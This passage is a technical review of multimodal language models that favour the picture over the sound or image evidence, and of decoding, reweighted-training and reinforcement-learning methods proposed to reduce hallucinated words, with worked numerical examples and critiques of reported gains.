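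Blocking the video in the final layers improved the descriptions of sound on the mismatched clips. The paper reports a recovery of "approximately 50% relative performance", with scores approaching those for matched clips, but doesn't explain what the 50 per cent is relative to. Given the earlier scores of 23 and 60 per cent, a rise by half would give about 35 per cent, and recovering half the loss would give about 42. Either would be a substantial improvement. VideoLLaMA 2.1 also improved a great deal, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 somewhat less.

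In one of the VideoLLaMA examples, a dog chases a chicken across a yard while the sound track contains only typing. The model's usual description gave barking as the main sound. With the video blocked, the model correctly reported a keyboard, but it also wrongly said that the video showed a person typing. The instruction had changed too, from describing both picture and sound to describing only the sound, so blocking the video may not fully explain the correct answer.

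Blocking the video may help because it removes misleading information from the picture, or because it increases the weight of everything else, since attention always adds up to 1. Suppose a word takes 65 per cent of its attention from text, 30 per cent from the video and 5 per cent from the audio. With the video blocked, the audio's share rises to 7 per cent. Either way, the model must already have had the information about the typing, since blocking a path adds nothing to the recording. Some wrong words therefore occur because the model doesn't use information it has.

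### One-letter answers and whole sentences

Suharitdamrong and colleagues dispute that picture and sound come together in the late layers. In their multiple-choice tests, information from the video and audio passed into the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the answer. Discarding all the video and audio tokens after layer 26, and much of the question after layer 29, hardly changed accuracy, which went from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent on questions about what someone said and from 46.58 to 46.59 per cent on visual recognition. They suggest that the late integration in the captioning study may instead be attention to sinks.

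Sinks could explain the high attention weights, but they explain the knockout results less well. Disrupting a sink might damage a caption, but it is unlikely to make the caption name the right sound. The two studies also tested different kinds of output. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may use other paths.

Work on still images supports that explanation. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, removed all image tokens after a chosen layer in models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Removing them fairly early did little harm to one-letter answers but made captions much worse. Captions approached their normal quality only when the image tokens stayed available into the later layers. However, replacing the image vectors of a late layer with those of an earlier one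 hardly changed the captions. The late layers apparently needed access to the image but did little further processing of it.

This makes sense if a model needs the image only once to choose a one-letter answer but has to return to it for each new detail of a caption. An AVSD answer of nine or ten words is probably more like a caption, so a method that speeds up multiple-choice answers by discarding the recording early could make a dialogue model less accurate on the words that depend on the recording.

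### Comparison with a model that has no sound

To find out where the preference for the picture came from, Selvakumar and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its vision-only base model. They prompted Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the sound in all 500 clips. For each word it wrote, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the same picture, instruction and preceding words, without the sound, and checked how highly it ranked that word.

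Of the tokens that described sounds, 66.06 per cent were the base model's top prediction and 85.36 per cent were among its top three. The average KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.4.

In one mismatched clip, a helicopter flies over a city while the sound track plays a baby crying and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported a helicopter and called the sound "clear and distinct". The vision-only base model would have chosen the same words. Qwen2.5-Omni also mentioned a child speaking, and the base model's predictions differed for those words, as expected if they came from the sound.

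Selvakumar and colleagues infer that training left only a weak path from sound to answer. Many models of this kind start from a vision-language model or train mostly on vision-language examples, and either could bias them toward answering from the picture. The researchers also tested InternOmni, a cleaner case because its training started from the vision-language model InternVL. In InternOmni's output, 70.62 per cent of the sound tokens were the base model's top prediction, and only 10.07 per cent fell outside its top three.

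These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because they combine matched and mismatched clips. If a dog is visibly barking, the two models would agree on "barking" even if Qwen2.5-Omni relied entirely on the sound. If both halves of the test produced equally many sound tokens, at least 32 per cent of those in the mismatched clips must have been the base model's first choice, even if all of those in the matched clips were. The picture's influence therefore can't all be legitimate inference, but the true figure for mismatched clips could be anything from 32 per cent up.

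The preceding words also help the base model. Once "the sound of a helicopter" is in the text, "flying" is easy to predict without any recording. The comparison can't show that training caused the bias, because nobody changed the training. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise similar models on different mixtures of picture and sound. The paper says only that the bias could "potentially" come from these sources.

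### Changing the word by contrast

Contrastive decoding tests the use of an input by changing how the program chooses each word. The program runs the model once with the full recording and once with part of it removed or distorted. It then favours the words that the full recording made more likely. With z for a token's logit with the full recording and z₀ for its logit with the degraded one, the new logit is

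$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,(z - z_0)$$

where α sets the strength of the contrast. The difference in brackets is closely related to the signed dependence score, except that here it affects which word the program writes.

Suppose a hammer is in view but the sound track has only birdsong. A model has to name the sound, and only two words are possible. These invented probabilities show the effect when α is 1:

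| Word | With the sound | Without the sound | After the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| hammering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| birdsong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The sound had already made "birdsong" four times as likely, but not likely enough to be chosen. The contrast amplifies that change, so the program now writes the correct word. If the model had given the same probabilities with and without the sound, the contrast would have changed nothing.

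The subtraction can also promote absurd words. If the sound raised "trombone" from one in a million to one in a thousand, the contrast would put it ahead of "hammering". Many versions therefore consider only words that were reasonably likely before the subtraction, for example those with at least a tenth of the top word's probability.

### MAD and TriCD

MAD, developed by Chung and colleagues, adjusts the contrast to the question. It first has the model classify the question as needing audio, video or both, and uses the probabilities of the three answers as weights. For a question about the kind of music in the background, the weights were 0.59 for audio, 0.16 for video and 0.25 for both. MAD then combines the logits from four runs: with both inputs, without video, without audio and with neither.

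With the published settings, the combined logit for that question is

$$3.25\,z_{\text{both}} + 1.85\,z_{\text{sound only}} + 0.78\,z_{\text{picture only}} - 1.88\,z_{\text{neither}}$$

MAD therefore does more than subtract. It also counts the prediction from the sound alone, in which the picture can't mislead the model.

TriCD, from Xing and colleagues, works on video without sound. One small network selects a way to corrupt the clip, for example by reversing, blurring or mirroring it. Another determines how to emphasise regions with prominent objects or movement. TriCD then shifts the final logit away from the prediction for the corrupted clip and towards the prediction for the emphasised one. The video model stays unchanged, while the two small networks are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

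| Method | Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | VideoLLaMA2 | CMM | 73.5% | 81.3% |
| MAD | VideoLLaMA2 | AVHBench | 77.4% | 79.4% |
| MAD | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | CMM | 72.7% | 81.4% |
| MAD | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | AVHBench | 76.9% | 81.6% |
| TriCD | Qwen3-VL-Instruct 8B | OmniVCHall | 67% | 73% |
| TriCD | VideoLLaMA3 7B | OmniVCHall | 60% | 67% |

MAD helped most where misleading inputs had caused many errors. For Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on the CMM questions with a misleading picture rose from 64.5 to 76.8 per cent. Only part of the gain came from the model's own assessment of which input mattered, since VideoLLaMA2 still reached 79.4 per cent on CMM with three equal weights.

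TriCD was tested on a tenth of OmniVCHall after its two networks had trained on seven-tenths of the same benchmark, so its results may partly reflect training on that style of question. The gain was largest on multiple-choice questions that combined several types of detail, where Qwen3-VL's score rose from 53 to 64 per cent.

Both methods are slow. TriCD raised the average time per question from 3.89 to 9.12 seconds. Chung and colleagues report 3.6 seconds per token for MAD with VideoLLaMA2 and 6.7 with Qwen2.5-Omni, but give no time for ordinary decoding. At those speeds, a ten-token answer would take 36 seconds with VideoLLaMA2 and 67 with Qwen2.5-Omni.

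### Whether the contrast finds the errors

A higher score doesn't prove that contrastive decoding recovered unused information. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argued that the method's improvements on POPE, a yes-or-no test about objects in photographs, were misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended this argument by measuring the method's effect on each answer.

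One study looked at questions about whether an object was in an image, to which LLaVA-1.5 had answered "yes". A useful contrast should push the answer towards "no" if the object is absent and leave it alone if the object is present. The most common method, which adds noise to the image, pushed 96.5 per cent of the wrong answers further towards "yes". Adding the same constant to the model's preference between "yes" and "no" on every question raised accuracy from 85.49 to 86.86 per cent, more than any of the three contrastive methods tested. The constant contains no information about any image, so it must have helped by correcting a general bias in the answers.

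In captions, much of the benefit came because the rule that excludes unlikely words has the side effect of making random sampling behave more like greedy search. When LLaVA-1.5 sampled its words freely, 57.4 per cent of its captions named an object that was not in the image. The figure was 57.2 per cent with the noisy-image contrast, 51.4 per cent with random numbers in place of the contrast, and 50.0 per cent with plain greedy search.

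Greedy search can't explain the gains from MAD and TriCD, because both studies already used deterministic decoding for their baselines. A general bias towards "yes" is harder to rule out for MAD, because CMM and AVHBench ask yes-or-no questions and Chung and colleagues didn't compare MAD with a constant. Xing and colleagues showed that the choice of contrast matters for TriCD. When they chose the distortions at random, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell to 63 per cent, below the 67 per cent it had without any contrast.

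These doubts make contrastive decoding weaker evidence of unused information than attention blocking, which led models to name sounds they had left out. In an example from MAD, a motorcycle stands with its engine off while someone mows grass nearby. Qwen2.5-Omni originally described the engine revving. With MAD, it no longer mentioned the engine, but it wrote that it couldn't tell what the sound was and still left out the mowing.

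## Training that gives extra weight to the words tied to the recording

If models get words that depend on the recording wrong because training gives them too little weight, penalizing errors on those words more heavily should help. Several teams have tried this, and most report better scores. Better scores support the explanation only if the gains come from words that depend on the recording, so readers need to know which words received extra weight and which answers improved.

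### Choosing words by their similarity to a document

The idea came to video dialogue from work on text. In *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained T5 to reply to users with facts from a Wikipedia passage. They believed that ordinary training concentrates on simple words such as "be" and "the" and neglects the words that carry the facts. They based this on the loss on each word of one example response at the start of training, which is weak evidence for a general claim.

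Their method, Focus Learning, gives each word of the reference response a weight based on its similarity to the passage. It looks up the word's vector in the model's vocabulary table, averages the vectors of all the words in the passage, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two. With s for this similarity, the weight is

$$w = 1 - \log(1 - s + 0.01)$$

A word with a similarity of 0 gets a weight of 0.99, a word with 0.5 gets 1.67, and a word with 0.9 gets 3.21. During training, the program multiplies the model's logits for each word by that word's weight before turning them into probabilities.

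On FaithDial, a dataset of such dialogues, the overlap between the model's replies and the passage rose from 59.2 to 65.1 per cent. Some of this gain follows from the method, since training gives extra weight to words that resemble the passage and the score counts words that appear in it. Human ratings are better evidence. Three people rated replies in 100 dialogues from 1 to 5, and average faithfulness rose from 2.80 to 3.11, while fluency hardly changed (3.62 and 3.59).

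The results depended on how the words were weighted. Deng and colleagues also tried a simple rule that gave a weight of 2 to every word with a similarity of at least 0.5 and left the other words' weights unchanged. The overlap was 57.2 per cent with no weighting, 52.6 with the simple rule and 66.1 with the smooth formula. Extra weight can therefore make the results worse, and the researchers acknowledge that their selection sometimes picks unimportant words.

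The similarity measure doesn't work for video. The vector for "chair" comes from the language model's vocabulary table, while the vectors for the frames come from a different network, so the angle between them has no meaning. Even if both were in a common space, averaging the frame vectors over a 30-second clip would mix the chair with everything else in the room. Liu and colleagues add that similarity gives a word the same weight for every model, although models get different words wrong.

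### How M2K-VDG changes the loss

M2K-VDG takes its weights from the predictions of models that have already been through training. Liu and colleagues first train these models in the usual way and use them to score every token of every reference answer. The score is either the loss or W_CF, the gap between the token's log-probabilities with and without the video, audio and history. They then turn the scores into weights and train a new model with them. For a token with score s_t in an answer of T tokens, the weight is

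$$w_t = 1 + \frac{s_t}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}$$

The fractions add up to 1, so each answer gains exactly 1 in extra weight, whatever its length and even if none of its words depend on the recording. No single weight can exceed 2.

As in Focus Learning, the program multiplies the logits by the weight inside the softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities:

$$P_w(y_t) = \frac{e^{\,w_t z_{y_t}}}{\sum_v e^{\,w_t z_v}}$$

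The new loss is minus the logarithm of this probability.

In the earlier example, "he is wearing a blue shirt and jeans", the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.05 and each of the seven other words a probability of 0.9. If each word's score is its loss, "blue" accounts for 3.00 of the total of 3.73, so it gets a weight of 1.80 and each of the other words gets 1.03.

Suppose "red" is the only other candidate for the colour. Multiplying the logits by 1.80 widens the gap between them, so the probability of "blue" drops from 0.05 to 0.005. The correction to the logit of "blue" is the weight times one minus this probability, or about 1.79, compared with 0.95 in ordinary training. The correction to each easy word stays at about 0.10.

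The effect changes as the model learns the word. The weight comes from the earlier model and stays at 1.80, but the correction shrinks faster than usual:

| Probability of "blue" before weighting | Ordinary correction | Correction with a weight of 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The method makes a smaller correction than ordinary training does when the model assigns the word a probability above about 0.72. Multiplying the loss by 1.80 would instead keep the correction 80 per cent larger at every stage.

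For the two clips with identical text, one with a blue shirt and one with a red shirt, a model that uses only the text gives each colour a probability of 0.5. If the other seven words still have a probability of 0.9, the colour's weight is 1.48, and the corrections to the text part become +0.74 and −0.74, which still cancel. The video part learns about one and a half times as fast. This helps if the video features differ clearly and training would otherwise have stopped too early, but it does little if the features differ so slightly that learning is a hundred times slower. If the model can memorise the colour from some detail in the dialogue history, the extra weight speeds that up too.

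W_CF may also give no extra weight to a word for which the earlier model ignored the recording, because it is zero when the video, audio and history left the word's probability unchanged. If ignored words were the main problem, the loss should be the better guide to which words need extra weight.

### What the extra weight gained

Liu and colleagues tested several sources of weights on VideoBART, their version of BART for video dialogue, using the DSTC10 release of AVSD.

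| Basis of the weights | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.384 | 0.987 |
| Loss | 0.388 | 1.002 |
| W_CF with the question alone | 0.393 | 1.002 |
| W_CF with video and audio | 0.390 | 1.007 |
| W_CF with dialogue history | 0.395 | 1.010 |
| W_CF with video, audio and history | 0.398 | 1.020 |

All the weights helped, and the full version of W_CF helped most, raising CIDEr by 0.018 over the loss. We would expect the reverse if the main benefit came from words that the earlier model had failed to take from the recording.

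Weights based on the question can't identify which words depend on the video or sound, yet they produced 45 per cent of the full gain in CIDEr and did better in BLEU-4 than weights based on the video and audio. Weights based on the history, which is also text, did slightly better than those based on the recording on both scores. Liu and colleagues conclude from the question's smaller gain that the method needs words tied to the video, audio and history. But the CIDEr scores for the three separate sources lie within 0.008 of one another, and they report no repeated runs that would show whether such a gap is more than chance.

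Much of the gain may therefore come from something all the weightings share, possibly the multiplication inside the softmax, which changes how confident the model becomes on every word with a weight above 1. A control with random weights, or with the extra weight spread evenly over each answer, would test this, but the published comparisons include neither.

The method does seem to raise AVSD scores on more than one system. Liu and colleagues applied it to five:

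| Base system | CIDEr before | CIDEr with M2K-VDG's weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV-trans | 0.566 | 0.629 |
| NLM | 0.804 | 0.964 |
| TSF | 0.957 (several models combined) | 0.957 |
| VideoGPT | 0.937 | 0.970 |
| VideoBART | 0.987 | 1.020 |

The "before" scores for AV-trans, NLM and TSF come from other teams' publications, so the large gain for NLM may partly reflect differences in how the two teams built and trained it. Liu and colleagues ran both versions of VideoGPT and VideoBART themselves, and both models showed the same small gain of 0.033.

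M2K-VDG had mixed results on MUSIC-AVQA. Its average accuracy was 72.9 per cent, just above the 72.3 per cent of COCA, the best earlier system in the comparison, and it led in five of the nine types of question. It did well at counting, scoring 82.4 per cent on questions about how many sounds there were, compared with COCA's 79.9. On questions about location that require both picture and sound, it scored only 64.1 per cent, compared with 70.8 for an earlier system called AVST.

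Liu and colleagues' formula can hardly give number words more weight than other answers in MUSIC-AVQA. This makes it unlikely that counting improved because number words are closely tied to the recording, the explanation they suggest. The answers are one word long, and if that word is a single token, its score divided by the sum of the scores is 1, so its weight is 2 whether it is a number, a "yes" or an instrument. (A marker for the end of the answer would take a small share of the extra weight if the program counted it as a token.) The comparison also leaves out VideoBART with ordinary training, so the lead over other systems may come from the base model or its features.

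None of these tests measures hallucination directly. The paper reports word overlap, accuracy, the WUPS similarity score and two example dialogues. Since the method already identifies anchor tokens, the researchers could have compared the loss on those tokens in new dialogues before and after the change. If the loss had dropped on anchor tokens but not on words like "he" or "the", that would have been much better evidence for their explanation than a rise in CIDEr.

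### Strengthening the sound

*HEAR* addresses neglect by changing the inputs. It weakens the picture as r, the estimated probability that a question is about sound, rises. The question "Is the vacuum cleaner working?" contains none of the usual keywords about sound, but its r is 0.74, so *HEAR* cuts the picture to about a quarter of its normal strength. For "What color is his hair?", r is 0.01.

In every second training step, the program hides about a tenth of the sound features, and the model has to reconstruct them from the neighbouring sound, the picture and the text. The researchers found that this worked best when they also penalised the model unless its reconstruction was better with the neighbouring sound and picture than without them. They make that comparison harder over time by hiding a wide stretch around the missing sound at first and narrowing it as training goes on.

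The table shows how each part affected CIDEr on the DSTC7 validation set, with one reference per question.

| Version | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Base model | 1.367 |
| Picture removed when a keyword appears | 1.427 |
| Inputs scaled by the classifier | 1.434 |
| Classifier and reconstruction | 1.467 |
| Classifier, reconstruction and added penalty | 1.492 |

On both test sets, the complete method raised the T5 model's CIDEr more than twice as much as THAM's penalty for copying did. On DSTC8, for example, the score rose from 1.263 to 1.359. Most of HEAR's gains came from questions about sound, which the researchers scored separately. This links the gains to the kind of answer the method was meant to improve, which the M2K-VDG experiments don't do.

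The scaling stays in place when the model answers new questions, so part of its benefit may come from reducing the influence of a misleading picture. Blocking attention to the video similarly improved Qwen2.5-Omni's descriptions of sound, without any training. The reconstruction steps, which are used only during training, and their added penalty account for nearly half of the gain on the validation set (0.058 of 0.125). They encourage the model to learn about the sound itself. A larger penalty on words such as "barks" doesn't do this if the model can predict the word from the picture.

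In one example, a user asked what genre of music was playing, and the model replied, "I can't be sure, but I think it's punk music." The researchers listened to the clip and found the music very quiet. They guess that the model had learned which sounds people find hard to make out. It may also have learned that people often begin answers about music that way, and one example isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

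HEAR still used coarse sound features of 128 numbers. The researchers planned to replace these with 768-number vectors from a speech network, and they thought that understanding speech would also require more training on speech data.

### Weights in newer image models

Recent work on supervised reweighting mostly concerns still images. Li and colleagues give more weight to tokens that the image makes easier to predict. With D for the dependence score, they start from

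$$1 + \lambda \max(D, 0)$$

and rescale the results so that the average weight in each sequence is 1. If λ is 1, "blue" has a D of 0.7 and the seven other words have 0, the weights are 1.56 for "blue" and 0.92 for each of the others. Unlike M2K-VDG, this gives no extra total weight to any example, and a sequence in which no word depends on the image gets ordinary training.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six tasks in turn, including driving scenes, stock charts and medical images, without reference answers. The model learned by predicting the questions about each image, so the weights applied to words in the questions. After the last task, they tested it on all six:

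| Measure | Ordinary training | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy after all six tasks | 51.0% | 56.9% |
| Average accuracy just after learning each task | 61.7% | 63.8% |
| Average later drop on the earlier tasks | 12.8 points | 8.2 points |

The weights raised final accuracy by 5.9 points. We can work out from the other two rows that about two-thirds of this gain came from forgetting less, and the rest, 2.1 points, from learning each task better. This fits the researchers' view that one task's text patterns, such as its answer format, interfere with other tasks. The result is evidence that less emphasis on text patterns can help a model, but accuracy on these tasks doesn't measure whether the model invents fewer details.

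In MMFlash, Feng and colleagues train the small model that proposes words with a weight that fades as it learns each word:

$$b\,\bigl(1 + g\,(1 - q)\bigr)$$

where q is the small model's current probability for the correct word and b is lower for words late in a proposed block. The factor g lies between 0 and 1. It is high if the image changes the larger model's prediction a lot and leaves it confident in one word. If the larger model is torn between two equally likely words, g is half what it would be with complete confidence.

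With b at 1 and g at 0.8, the weight is 1.76 when q is 0.05 and 1.08 when q is 0.9. Training can therefore focus on words that depend on the image without overtraining on those the small model already predicts well. Feng and colleagues compute the dependence scores once, before training, so the weighting adds little computation.

For Qwen3.5-4B, the larger model accepted an average of 5.70 tokens at a time, compared with 5.12 when the small model was trained on the same data with the earlier method. Generation was 3.00 times as fast as normal, up from 2.72. However, MMFlash also changed the factor for a word's position in the block, and the researchers didn't test the visual part of the weight separately. The training treats whatever the larger model wrote as correct, so it isn't meant to reduce hallucination. If the larger model mentioned a fridge that wasn't in the recording, the small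 one learns to propose "fridge".

### Wrong words in the references

Extra weight can magnify the effect of errors in the references. In the example where one reference in ten gives the wrong shirt colour, a model that always identifies the colour correctly learns to assign it a probability of 0.9. If the loss is used as the score and the other seven words each have a probability of 0.9, M2K-VDG's weight for the colour is 1.13 when the reference is right and 1.76 when it is wrong. This raises the wrong references' share of the total weight on colours from 10 to 15 per cent.

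W_CF can also give a wrong word a higher score than a correct one. If a model with only the question gives each colour a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.59 for a correct colour and 1.61 for a wrong one. Keeping the sign of the difference between the predictions with and without the recording would distinguish the correct colour from the wrong one.

*Seeing the Image* (2024) bases each reference word's weight in the loss on a signed score, which is the word's logit with the image minus its logit without it. In one example, the caption correctly mentions a red truck on a busy street but also mentions a black car, which contradicts the image. The words for the truck and the street scored high, and those for the car scored low. Li and colleagues' formula has a similar safeguard, because it gives no bonus to a word that the image makes less likely.

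*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) recommends the opposite approach of emphasizing image-negative tokens, the reference words that the image makes less likely. Image-positive tokens are those that the image makes more likely. The researchers compared raising the loss on each group while keeping the overall size of the loss the same. By default, they start this reweighting halfway through training, so that the model can first learn to judge which words depend on the image. They never reduce the weight of the marker that ends an answer, because doing so changed the length of the model's answers.

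There is a good argument for this choice. If the towels are on a chair and the model mistakes it for a bed, the video lowers the probability of "chair", the word that needs more training. A method that rewards only positive scores would give that word no extra weight. But if the towels are on a bed and the reference wrongly has "chair", extra weight trains the model to contradict the video. The score is negative in both cases, so the better policy depends on how often words with negative scores are errors in the references. For AVSD, finding out would mean checking a sample of these words against the clips.

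Reference replies in dialogue data can be very poor. FaithDial changed more than 80 per cent of the replies in an older dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, to make them faithful to the passages. When Deng and colleagues trained on the uncorrected replies, Focus Learning still raised the overlap between the model's replies and the passage from 60.7 to 64.0 per cent on new topics. Its weights come from the passage, so an invented word that resembles nothing in the passage gets little extra weight, however badly the model predicts it. Video dialogue has no equally simple outside source to check words against.

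### When the whole answer is a grounded word

Reweighting the words within an answer can't help if the answer is a single word that depends on the image, because there are no other words to weight it against. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025) trained models on such questions. In one task, an image shows labelled points, some joined by lines, and the model has to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether two points are connected. Both answers are equally common.

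LLaVA-1.5 got 50.0 per cent of these questions right before training and 46.8 per cent after ordinary training on about 4,300 of them. The training did not help, even though the loss was applied to the words that mattered. On another task, counting how often two lines crossed, ordinary training raised the model's accuracy from 27.9 to 49.1 per cent, so the usual loss can teach some visual skills but not others.

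Esmaeilkhani and Latecki argue that the loss on the next word is a weak and indirect signal of where in the image to look, so they add a penalty on the model's attention. For each training image, a program maps the relevant patches, such as those where the lines cross. The penalty is the KL divergence between this map and the last answer token's attention to the image, averaged over the layers. On the counting task, accuracy rose to at least 55 per cent, a gain of roughly 14 correct answers on 240 test questions.

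Both versions started from the same model, so the image features must already have contained some information that ordinary training left unused. The lack of progress on connected points is harder to interpret, because an encoder may lose thin lines before its output reaches the language model.

This method requires the location of the evidence. For photographs, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki take it from existing boxes or points that mark objects. In AVSD, the DSTC10 labels mark when the evidence occurs, so they could direct a model's attention to the right few seconds of picture and sound, but not to an object within the frame, such as a chair.

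## Reinforcement learning and preference training aimed at seeing and hearing

Supervised training shows the model the correct word at every position, so researchers can give extra weight to "chair". Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they write their own answers and a program scores each answer as a whole. If a model writes "bed", its answer gets a low score that doesn't show which word was wrong.

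### One reward for every word

A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer a reward R, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage A of answer i compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

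Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. If two of five answers are correct, each token in the correct answers gets an advantage of +1.22 and each token in the wrong ones gets −0.82.

Suppose a 100-token answer about the towel video contains four grounded tokens: "towel", "folds", "leaves" and "chair". If the answer is correct and every token gets equal credit, these four get 4 per cent of it. If the answer is wrong only because the model wrote "bed" instead of "chair", then "towel" gets as much blame as "bed". Over many answers this partly averages out, because "bed" appears mostly in wrong answers and "towel" in both kinds. The model can still learn, but more slowly and with more noise.

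Tokens given equal credit can also get different corrections, because the correction to a token's logit is proportional to 1 minus its probability, as in ordinary training. If the four grounded tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the other 96 each have 0.95, the four get 29 per cent of the total correction.

Words the model rarely writes are harder to correct. If "chair" has a probability of 0.05, and only answers with "chair" count as correct, all five answers will be wrong 77 per cent of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Supervised training would have pushed the model toward "chair" every time.

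### How PGPO redistributes the credit

PGPO (Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization), from Ye and colleagues, moves credit towards tokens with high dependence scores. It starts from the KL divergence S between the predictions with and without the image. Because a few tokens have extremely high scores, it replaces S with log(1 + S), then rescales the results within each answer so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. With I for the rescaled score, the weight of a token is

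$$\omega = \begin{cases} I/0.4 & \text{if } I < 0.4 \\ 1 + 2\,\dfrac{I - 0.4}{0.6} & \text{if } I \ge 0.4 \end{cases}$$

Tokens below the threshold of 0.4 therefore lose credit, and tokens above it gain up to three times as much. The last step multiplies all the weights by the same number so that they add up to the length of the answer. Without this step, the advantages in a group would no longer average zero. The table applies the method to the 100-token answer, with invented scores.

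| Tokens | Score I | Weight before the last step | Final weight | Share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chair" | 1.0 | 3 | 14.3 | 14% |
| "towel", "folds", "leaves" | 0.7 each | 2 each | 9.5 each | 29% |
| The other 96 | 0.05 on average | 0.125 on average | 0.6 on average | 57% |

The four grounded tokens now receive 43 per cent of the credit instead of 4 per cent. But the method doesn't identify which token made an answer wrong. If the model read a diagram correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake, the numbers it read correctly receive most of the penalty.

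PGPO also does little to correct words that the model wrote without using the image, because they have low scores and lose credit. Since the highest score in every answer becomes 1, some token gets the maximum weight even if the model barely used the image.

Ye and colleagues prove that PGPO reduces the noise from tokens that don't depend on the image. Their proof assumes that the weights of the other tokens stay near 1, but the last step can raise them far above that. If every token's gradient were equally noisy, the total noise in the example would be at least five times that of GRPO, because the squares of the weights add up to 510 or more instead of 100. In the experiments, though, training was more stable with PGPO than with DAPO, an extension of GRPO that, among other changes, skips questions whose answers all earn the same reward. The larger of the two models collapsed in accuracy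 near the end of training with DAPO.

### The reported gain of 18.7 per cent

The abstract of the PGPO paper gives an average gain of 18.7 per cent. This is the difference in percentage points from the models before any reinforcement learning, so it includes everything that GRPO would have achieved by itself. Ye and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 39,000 or so problems with each method. The table gives the average accuracy on seven benchmarks. (One of them, MathVerse, counts more than the others because the average also includes a subset of it as a separate score.)

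| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| GRPO | 43.8% | 50.9% |
| DAPO | 43.8% | 52.7% |
| VPPO | 45.3% | 54.1% |
| PGPO | 46.0% | 54.7% |

PGPO beats GRPO by 2.2 points with the smaller model and 3.8 with the larger. DAPO is the fairer comparison because PGPO uses DAPO's training recipe, and PGPO beats it by 2.2 and 2.0 points, respectively. DAPO's score for the larger model comes from before the collapse. When Ye and colleagues added PGPO's weights to plain GRPO in the smaller model, the score rose by only 1.0 point.

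The extra run without the image added about 11 per cent to the training time. Giving DAPO the same extra time raised its average by only 0.1 points, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The settings matter more. On MathVerse, two of the six combinations of threshold and boost that Ye and colleagues tried scored below DAPO.

Only lowering the credit of low-scoring tokens worked better than only raising the credit of high-scoring ones. The first version scored 60.3 per cent on MathVerse and the second 59.0, compared with 58.8 for DAPO and 62.1 for the full method. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving less credit to words such as "the". However, if the first version also included the full method's last step, lowering some weights would have raised the others.

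### Filtering by dependence, and adding uncertainty

VPPO, an older method, compares the predictions for the original image with those for a copy in which random patches are black, and updates the model only on tokens that depend enough on the image. If it selected exactly the four grounded tokens in the example, the other 96 would get no direct correction, so an error in a connecting step of the reasoning could go uncorrected.

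VPPO's advantage over GRPO varies between studies. Ye and colleagues found advantages of 1.5 and 3.2 points, but Cho and colleagues found only 0.2 and 0.03 points for models of the same sizes. Cho and colleagues trained on about 2,100 geometry problems for 16 steps, so their models may have had too little training for the difference to appear.

*PEAR* (2026) describes a way to give credit to uncertain words too, including connecting words such as "since" and "therefore". Let v be a token's dependence score and h its uncertainty, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each answer. The uncertainty here is the token's loss. The weight, before a similar last step, is

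$$1 + 1.2\,\bigl[v + (1 - v)\,e\bigr]$$

where e is zero if h is below 0.5 and otherwise rises to 1 as the square of the excess. "Therefore" might have a v of 0.05 and an h of 1, which gives it a weight of 2.2, the same as the most image-dependent token. The method is also much gentler than PGPO. If none of the other 96 tokens in the example had high uncertainty, the four grounded tokens would hold 7 per cent of the credit rather than 43.

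Separating the two signals shows that dependence contributed less than the emphasis on grounding would suggest:

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.3% |
| DAPO | 44.4% |
| Dependence only | 42.5% |
| Uncertainty only | 44.9% |
| Both | 46.3% |

The researchers found that weights based on dependence alone did worse than plain DAPO, which conflicts with Ye and colleagues' results. They suspect that a score this uneven needs a special mapping, which PGPO's threshold may provide. They didn't repeat every setting with different random seeds, so chance may also have affected the result.

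Some of *PEAR*'s other results raise doubts about whether its gains reflect better vision. The trained models also improved on text-only problems. POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in photographs, comes closest of the published tests to measuring hallucination. PEAR scored 86.1 on it at both model sizes, slightly below GRPO's 86.6 and 86.8.

Another use of uncertainty comes closer to finding the wrong word. In *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, Zhang and Liao (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each of 100 questions 128 times. In correct answers, the model was less uncertain about tokens that depended more on the image, but in wrong answers it remained uncertain even about tokens that depended heavily on the image, as we would expect if it used the image but couldn't make out the detail.

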